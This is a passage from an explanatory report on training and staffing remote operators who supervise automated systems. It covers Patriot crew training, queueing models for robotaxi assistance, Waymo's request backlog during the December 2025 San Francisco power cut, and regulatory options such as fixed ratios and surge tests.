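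The experiment also didn't compare practice with no practice or with another form of training, so it can't show that training works. Its practical suggestion is still sensible, because repetition alone may strengthen whatever habits a trainee starts with, and an instructor who looks only at the total score could miss a decline in one of the two jobs.

### What Patriot crews say they need

The most detailed analysis of training for supervisory control is about Patriot, the US Army's system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Patriot crews monitor an automated system, change its settings and decide whether to fire. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators, and asked each to rank eight problems by how badly the problems could harm a mission, with eight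 as the worst.

An incomplete understanding of how the system works had the highest average, 6.9, followed by difficulty in combining critical information, at 5.6. Soldiers said they learned much of what they knew about the system by studying on their own, often while deployed, and that their courses taught procedures more than the reasons for them. An operator might know which setting to change after a particular message without knowing how the change affects the system.

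Accepting the system's recommendations uncritically scored only 3.0. Most soldiers said the Army stressed this danger so heavily that they would not simply obey the system when deciding whether to fire. They may be right, since years of drills are much more thorough than a laboratory warning. But 80% of the students whom Bahner and colleagues had only warned missed the first silent fault. The soldiers with the deepest technical knowledge of Patriot were also the most concerned about uncritical acceptance.

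Drzymala and colleagues propose seven changes:

- Score supervisory skills separately from the outcome of an exercise.
- Teach why the system does something, as well as how to operate it.
- Give operators an early understanding of how crews and commanders fit together.
- Let them practise thinking through the indirect effects of their actions.
- Teach crews how to coordinate, so that they don't have to work it out by trial and error.
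- Teach which data and messages they need for situation awareness, and where these come from.
- Train crew members in each other's roles before deployment.

Drzymala and colleagues did not test any of these proposals, which are informed suggestions based on interviews, observations of training and earlier research. Scoring supervisory skills separately looks the most useful, because without it nobody could tell whether the other six worked. A crew can supervise badly and still shoot down the right missile, just as a robotaxi can get through a junction despite an operator's careless answer.

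The analysis also identifies staying alert through a quiet watch as a skill that ordinary training barely covers. Patriot operators typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time when deployed, but seldom monitor the system for long periods before that. Short simulator sessions would also give robotaxi operators little practice at this. A company could provide that practice more easily than an army by putting trainees on full shifts beside an experienced operator, though nobody has shown that practice slows the decline in attention.

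### Practice and the number of vehicles

Trained operators might be able to supervise more vehicles safely, but these experiments can't show it. Blitch, Reddy and colleagues, and the Duke researchers gave each participant one drone, and Bahner and colleagues had students supervise one life-support system. Cummings and colleagues varied training and automation, but not the number of vehicles.

Training could matter more as the number of vehicles rises. People become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, according to the review of complacency, and this happens more with a large fleet. But a large fleet could also cancel the benefit of training. The trained students in Bahner and colleagues' study made 19 checks a minute on one system, which would be about two a minute per vehicle if spread over nine vehicles.

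Participants also improve during an experiment, which makes the effect of fleet size harder to measure. In *NAVI*, Chen, Korver and Phillips piloted a simulator for robotaxi assistance with two people and concluded that future participants need a training period first, because the two reported a strong learning effect. Practice can easily outweigh the effect a researcher wants to measure. In Blitch's experiment, the descent error fell by 53% between the first and fifth landings for the autopilot group and by 43% for the manual group, and both improvements were larger than the average difference between the groups.

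Suppose that an operator takes 10 seconds to respond with four vehicles and 12 seconds with eight, and that everyone is two seconds faster in their second session:

| Order of sessions | Response with four vehicles | Response with eight vehicles | Apparent effect of the larger fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four first, then eight | 10 s | 10 s | None |
| Eight first, then four | 8 s | 12 s | 4 s slower |
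| Half of participants in each order | 9 s | 11 s | 2 s slower |

The first order hides the true effect of fleet size, and the second makes it look twice as large. The second order would make the larger fleet look worse even if fleet size had no effect.

Using both orders gives the right answer here only because practice in either session makes people faster by the same amount. If a session with eight vehicles made people four seconds faster instead of two, the average time with four vehicles would fall to 8 seconds and the larger fleet would appear to add 3 seconds. Letting everyone practise until they stop improving avoids most of this error.

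Rare failures are harder to study because each person is surprised only by the first one. Among the students who had only been warned, the share who missed a silent failure fell from 80% to 22% after a single example. If an experiment shows each person a silent failure with three cars, then with five and then with nine, most people will be on their guard after the first. Fleet size could then appear to make no difference, even if it matters a great deal to an operator who has never seen such a failure.

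### Licences and qualifications

Companies and governments have to set requirements for operators without waiting for better experiments. Senator Edward J. Markey's office found that operators' qualifications vary across the American robotaxi industry and that no federal standards govern them.

The best-known dispute is over whether remote agents who work overseas should hold an American driving licence. Half of Waymo's remote agents work overseas, and Waymo requires them to hold a local licence instead. No other company in the inquiry has a similar policy. Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for an American one, because road rules differ between countries.

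This is a reasonable argument, but the office does not compare the mistakes of agents with and without American licences, and the agent in the Austin school bus case was not overseas. A licence also shows that someone can control a car, but agents who answer questions do not control one. Motional employs a few agents who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability, and there is no apparent reason they would be worse at the job. A test of local traffic rules, with video clips of school buses, road works and police officers directing traffic, would measure the relevant knowledge more directly.

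Waymo requires agents to hold a certificate for each type of request, which matches their work more closely. How much this protects passengers depends on what the test includes. An agent could pass by answering routine questions correctly, without ever having to reject a misleading suggestion.

Germany instead created a legal role, the technical supervisor. Under the draft law that Schwindt, Heller and colleagues (2023) worked from in *Who Will Drive Automated Vehicles?*, the supervisor must be a human who can approve a manoeuvre or switch off the automated driving. They recommend splitting the role between a dispatcher, who would monitor the fleet and talk to passengers and emergency services, and a teleoperator, who would approve manoeuvres or guide the vehicle.

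The two jobs would need different people. Dispatchers would mainly need to coordinate well, while teleoperators would need to understand a scene quickly from cameras and maps and cope with sudden stress after long periods with little to do. Because no such control centres existed to study, Schwindt and colleagues based these requirements on published research, comparisons with air and rail staff, and a workshop with developers of automated vehicles and control-centre displays. The requirements are plausible, but nobody has tested whether people who meet them supervise better.

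Coping with sudden stress after hours of quiet is also much harder to certify than knowledge of traffic rules. A written exam can't measure it, and a one-hour simulator test would be too short for boredom to set in. Patriot crews rarely practise a similar skill before deployment.

### A trial that would settle the question

A convincing trial would randomly assign new operators to one of two courses of equal length, since a longer course might help simply by giving people more time with the controls. Both groups would use the same simulator, but only one would practise with vehicles that fail silently or make bad suggestions.

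The test should come weeks or months after training and include types of failure that neither group has seen, because the trainees in Bahner and colleagues' study applied their training narrowly. It should also include many vehicles that need no help, because otherwise a course that made operators intervene every time would look successful.

To find out whether training allows larger fleets, researchers would need to test separate groups with, say, three and nine vehicles. A silent failure can surprise each person only once, so each would provide a single result and the study would need many people. By the standard calculation, showing that training cuts missed failures from 50% to 25% at one fleet size would take about 58 people per group. Showing that the benefit is only half as large with nine vehicles as with three would take about 460 people in each of four groups, or more than 1,800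 in total.

A study that counted how often operators check their vehicles would need far fewer participants, because each person provides many observations, but these counts may be a poor substitute for measuring whether operators catch faults. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the students who caught the first silent fault had not checked the system significantly more than those who missed it.

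A robotaxi company could easily run the simpler comparison, with 58 people per group, because it has to train its recruits anyway. The larger comparison would probably need several companies to teach the same two courses and pool their results.

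## How many operators a fleet needs when requests coincide

The fan-out formula does not account for requests that coincide. Two vehicles will sometimes request help in the same minute by chance, and a single event, such as a power cut, can trigger hundreds of requests at once. A ratio of 43 vehicles per agent may therefore be comfortable on an ordinary afternoon but unmanageable during a power cut.

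### Waiting for one of several operators

Telephone companies once had to work out how many switchboard operators they needed to answer calls that came at random. The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang developed a formula, known as Erlang C, for how long callers would wait. It also applies to requests from vehicles.

Take a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each of which asks for one minute of help every two hours. The fleet makes 500 requests an hour, which is 500 minutes of work, so it keeps an average of 8.3 operators busy. Call this load a, and the number of operators on duty c. If requests arrive independently and vary randomly in length, then:

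Q = (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a)

chance of waiting = Q / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + Q)

mean wait = chance of waiting × average length of a request / (c − a)

With 12 operators, the chance of waiting is about 18%, and the mean wait is 0.18 × 60 / (12 − 8.3), or about 3 seconds.

| Operators on duty | Vehicles per operator | Time each operator is busy | Requests that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
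| 9 | 111 | 93% | 76% | 68 s |
| 10 | 100 | 83% | 49% | 18 s |
| 12 | 83 | 69% | 18% | 3 s |
| 15 | 67 | 56% | 3% | 0.2 s |

Nine operators can handle the work, but they have so little slack that any cluster of requests takes a long time to clear. Twelve would be a sensible choice and would stay just below the 70% level at which performance tends to suffer.

Suppose an event makes every vehicle request help ten times as often. The fleet then makes 5,000 requests an hour and the 12 operators can answer 720, so the backlog starts growing by 4,280 an hour. The growth slows as more vehicles stop, because a vehicle that is already waiting makes no new requests. About half of the 1,000 vehicles would be at a standstill after ten minutes. Eventually only about 144 would be running at any moment, and each of the others would wait about 70 minutes for an answer.

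If the event ended after those first ten minutes, the operators would still need nearly an hour and a half to clear the queue, because ordinary requests would keep arriving. Doubling the staff to 24 would not prevent the collapse. To do that, the company would need at least 84 operators, who would be busy 10% of the time on a normal day. A slightly more cautious ratio therefore gives almost no protection against a surge of this size. It is much cheaper to stop the vehicles from sending the same request hundreds of times, or to take vehicles off the road before the queue builds up.

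### Staffing models for remote operators

Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond safety drivers*, used Erlang's formulas to estimate how many remote drivers American cities would need at their busiest time if 10% of vehicles were driverless. They assumed that a vehicle needs help once every 11,000 miles and that each case takes ten minutes on average, and they allowed no more than one request in 1,000 to arrive when every remote driver was busy. New York would need 103 remote drivers and Buffalo 13.

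They also recognised that requests cluster. If a tree falls across a road, the first car to reach it needs help, and so do the cars behind. To allow for this, they recalculated staffing with more variable demand. When the variance was four times that of independent requests, New York needed 122 remote drivers (18% more) and Buffalo needed 18 (38% more). A large team absorbs ordinary clusters better than a small one, but neither increase would help much if requests rose tenfold.

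The figure of 11,000 miles makes these estimates very optimistic. It was the best rate that any company reported in California in 2018, and it counts disengagements, in which a test car's automated driving was switched off, rather than questions from a car to a remote agent. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) cites a news report that the robotaxi company Cruise needed a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles in San Francisco. Even if each intervention took only 30 seconds, Cruise's rate would create over 100 times as much work per mile as these estimates assume.

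The paper's headline claim, that one remote driver could replace 14,840 human drivers, also does not seem to fit its results. New York would have about 9.4 billion driverless miles a year, or 91 million for each of its 103 remote drivers. About 6,700 average Americans drive that many miles in a year.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) modelled a different arrangement, in which software predicts a difficult situation, generates several versions of what might happen and sends them all to people to answer. Requests therefore arrive in batches, and a staffing plan has to cover the chance that a batch contains more requests than there are people available. This is more realistic than treating every task as independent, though a batch from one car is still a much smaller problem than simultaneous requests from all the cars in a district.

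Some requests cannot wait. In *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, Hickert, Li and Wu (2021) considered automated cars joining a motorway. In their scheme, a remote operator takes control only if the car and another vehicle could both reach the merging point within a few seconds. If every operator is busy, the car merges unsupervised. The researchers therefore calculate the share of merges for which no operator is free, rather than the length of a queue.

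In the 2024 study, Hickert and colleagues applied this idea to 1,097 merging points in three Californian counties, using a simulation based on one Wednesday's traffic in August 2018. These are the numbers of operators needed for cars that do not communicate with one another:

| County | Mean, 25% of vehicles automated | Maximum, 25% automated | Mean, 75% automated | Maximum, 75% automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
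| Orange | 7.2 | 24 | 21.5 | 59 |
| San Bernardino | 5.7 | 22 | 17.0 | 49 |
| Los Angeles | 8.1 | 32 | 24.2 | 67 |

The maximum was about three to four times the mean. Part of that gap comes from the difference between night and day, which a company can plan for with shifts. But demand in Los Angeles also had an afternoon spike that Hickert and colleagues describe as unpredictable. This was a normal weekday, and a storm or a major crash could produce a much higher peak.

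Even the maximum number of supervisors needed is far below one per car, which would take up to 5,067 people in Los Angeles with 25% automation. When cars shared their plans and moved over to let one another in, the maximum for Los Angeles with 75% automation fell from 67 to 38.

### What the models assume about people

These savings depend on operators being able to take over very quickly. The 2021 model uses a window of five to eight seconds and the 2024 study uses five. Hickert and colleagues support the five-second figure by citing a review in which more than 80% of the average takeover times were shorter. But averages don't show how long the slowest people took, and the studies in that review were of drivers taking over their own automated cars. A remote operator has to understand an unfamiliar scene through a video link, possibly seconds after finishing with another car. The researchers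 say that the system's safety still depends on human performance, and they leave breaks and time between tasks to later work.

Hampshire and colleagues likewise call for research on operators' accuracy, speed and fatigue. Their calculations treat all remote drivers as equally skilled and equally fast throughout a shift, but a small change in speed can have a large effect on a queue. If tiredness or inexperience made each request in the earlier example take 75 seconds instead of 60, with the same number of vehicles per operator, the share of requests that wait would rise from 18% to 54% and the mean wait from 3 seconds to 26.

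The models also leave out wrong answers. An operator who hurries can shorten the queue but make more mistakes, like the one that sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin. If a wrong answer leaves the car stuck, it also leads to another request. A staffing plan judged only by waiting time could therefore seem to improve while operators make more mistakes.

### The San Francisco power cut

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before going. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and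 slow answers added to the congestion.

Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The city's emergency and transport agencies responded in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together, the two documents give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals fail, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
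| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests from cars rise far above their usual volume |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stationary Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
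| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about automated cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without outside help, an average of about two per car. Some accounts mistake the number of stops for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), for example, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis were affected. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two, but the city's agencies found at least four incidents in which first responders had moved a car.

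### How much the backlog contributed

The backlog was probably the main reason cars stood at dark signals in the early evening. Waymo acknowledges that some cars waited there for an answer, and the timing fits, since the cars had operated for hours before requests surged at about 5 p.m. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. That seems fair, because Waymo let the surge run for almost an hour before suspending rides.

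But the backlog does not explain every stop. The car that blocked firefighters did so at 2:20 p.m., more than two and a half hours before the surge. Waymo says the 1,593 stops include cars held up by traffic or other drivers. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks failed too. Some cars may therefore have lost contact with their agents. Robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as a separate case.

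A rough calculation suggests that a simple shortage of agents is not the full explanation. If Waymo had 70 agents on duty, as it did in February, and each answer took 30 seconds, agents with no other work could have answered one question for each of the 7,000 crossings in 50 minutes. The cars asked at only some crossings, so either the answers took much longer than 30 seconds, far fewer than 70 agents were free and qualified to give them, or the connections were poor. Nobody outside the company can tell which, because Waymo has not published the number of requests, the time agents took to answer or the number on duty that evening.

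No regulator appears to have published an estimate of how many stops the backlog caused. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) attributes the stops to the dark signals and says the cars completed their trips, although people had to retrieve some of them. The city's agencies say they cannot easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. They identified 42 incidents involving automated cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but believe staff were too busy to record many others.

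The surge also overwhelmed Waymo's telephone line for first responders. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to it, totalling two hours and 36 minutes, or about five minutes each. Most of that time was spent on hold, and one member of staff was on the line for 53 minutes. A ratio of remote agents to vehicles therefore covers only one of the queues that can fill up at the same time. Stranded cars need remote agents, the people they obstruct call the hotline, and roadside crews have to collect the cars that cannot move.

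Suspending rides did not solve the problem at once either. The city received most of its reports after the suspension, possibly because cars still had to find somewhere to park or drive back through the same dark junctions.

### What changed afterwards

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests from its cars. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, so the cars send fewer requests about dark signals. An internal alert also warns staff when such requests suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. In the earlier example, two minutes into the surge, about 140 of the 1,000 vehicles would already have stopped, so an alert is only useful if somebody has the authority to respond immediately.

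At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added, KQED reports. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, lists more training for hotline staff and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. Waymo would not say when it would have enough capacity to guarantee faster responses.

Marking an area as dark is a good solution for power cuts, but it doesn't help with other events that affect many cars. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and had to be towed (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). More remote agents could hardly have cleared that traffic. San Francisco's mayor then asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco,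 *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

When a storm flooded streets on 18 November 2026, Waymo acted earlier. It said that it had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams. Taking cars off the road is a sensible precaution when a company can foresee the problem, but nobody forecast the substation fire.

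### Teams that share vehicles

Sharing vehicles among a team of operators, the m:N arrangement, helps when a few vehicles have trouble while the rest are fine. When 12 operators share the whole fleet of 1,000, 18% of requests wait and the mean wait is 3 seconds. If the company splits the fleet into ten groups of 100, each with its own pair of operators, it employs 20 operators, yet 25% of requests wait and the mean wait is 13 seconds. Waits are longer because one pair can be overloaded while another has nothing to do.

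The drawback of sharing is that the operator who answers may never have seen that vehicle before. If understanding an unfamiliar scene adds 15 seconds to every request, a shared team of 20 answers almost every request immediately but takes 75 seconds to handle each one. A dedicated pair takes 60 seconds after an average wait of 13 seconds. The vehicle is stuck for about the same time in both cases, so sharing does not shorten the delay on an ordinary day.

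The shared team does much better in a local surge. If one group's requests rise fivefold, its own pair can answer fewer than half of them, while the shared team is busy only 73% of the time, even with the extra 15 seconds. Hickert and colleagues found a similar benefit from combining the operators of their three counties, and the benefit grew as they required higher reliability. But their calculation assumes that tasks are independent. A storm across all three counties would remove much of the advantage, because no county would have operators to spare.

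*A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), written for MITRE, compares operations centres for automated vehicles with those in fields such as aviation and healthcare. It concludes that a shared queue of requests needs fewer staff than assigning vehicles to particular operators, but provides less active oversight.

The review also recommends floating staff who can move to whichever team is busiest, an idea taken from a hospital group's pool of nurses. This should work well for ordinary peaks. Rudin and colleagues suggest that such a pool may remove the need to adjust staffing ratios when demand rises, but this is too optimistic for a large surge. In the tenfold example, a company with 12 operators would need at least 72 more who could start work within minutes.

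Moving work between sites is harder than moving it between desks because operators trained on one area may not know the streets or systems of another. Rudin and colleagues therefore recommend that experienced local staff brief the incoming team. They also suggest open voice channels, like those in space-shuttle mission control, so that people in different places can follow the same events. An assistant watching three vehicles would listen to at least three channels. This could make handovers easier, but it could also distract operators, as chat messages did in research cited by Chancey and Politowicz. The teams Porat and colleagues studied had coordination problems even in the same control room.

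The evidence on handovers is therefore much weaker than the case for sharing. To measure how much handovers impair performance, researchers could give the same requests to operators who had been watching the vehicle and to operators who had not, and compare their speed and accuracy. They would also need to vary team size, since a larger team has more people to share the work but has to coordinate more.

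### Fixed ratios and demonstrated performance

The simplest legal limit is one vehicle per person at a time. The FAA's standard rules for small drones set this limit for remote pilots, although a company can apply for a waiver to exceed it. In August 2025, the agency proposed Part 108, a separate set of rules meant to allow routine flights beyond the operator's sight without individual waivers.

The FAA already uses a more flexible approach when it assesses whether some commercial drones are safe to fly. According to Rudin and colleagues, the company proposes a number of aircraft per pilot and must then show that the system works at that ratio across its full range of conditions, including different weather and routes. If nothing fails in the tests, the company may operate at that ratio.

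These tests are better than a single limit for every design because they take account of the software, the display and the job. But passing them doesn't prove that failures are rare. A company that completes 100 hours without a failure has shown, with 95% confidence, only that failures occur less often than about once every 33 hours. Companies would also learn little about surges unless the tests included many aircraft needing help at the same time. The review suggests that companies could find their own limit by adding vehicles until failures appear and setting the ratio near that point, which would leave very little margin when conditions are worse than usual.

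Rudin and colleagues describe a second method, which measures how often operators are overloaded and assigns each operator fewer vehicles if this happens too often. One hospital study they cite gives some support for using workload as a warning sign, since intensive care patients were less likely to survive when nurses' workload was above a certain level. Workload is a less certain warning sign for vehicles, because the Wing pilots who missed the change in the weather had normal workload scores.

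California's rules for driverless cars, which took effect in April 2026, appear to set no maximum number of vehicles per operator, but they do limit response times. Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. They must also direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official request, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The Department of Motor Vehicles can now order a company to run fewer cars, whereas previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

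These rules would have addressed the worst delays in the San Francisco power cut, but they set no time limit for answering cars' requests for help, only for answering people. Under the new reporting requirement, a company must report a car that stops in a traffic lane and needs a person to retrieve or drive it, and must state whether several of its cars were immobile at once. It does not have to report a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes until an agent replies, then drives away. The state's utilities commission collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but companies treat the details as confidential.

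A fixed ratio is still useful because an inspector can check it by counting people and vehicles, and because it stops a company from gradually cutting its staff during a long period without incidents. But no reasonable ratio would have kept the example fleet moving through a tenfold surge. A limit of 50 vehicles per operator would require 20 operators, and about 760 of the 1,000 vehicles would still end up at a standstill.

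A surge test would be more useful. A regulator could require a company to replay the requests from 20 December 2025, scaled up to its present fleet, with its present software and staff, and measure how many cars stop in traffic lanes and how long the slowest answers take. The test should also include unfamiliar events, since a company could otherwise prepare only for traffic lights that lose power. San Francisco's agencies have asked for something similar: emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. They also want data on the number, length and location of stops during emergencies. Waymo voluntarily released its total for the power cut, but said it did not waive its claim to keep such data confidential in future.
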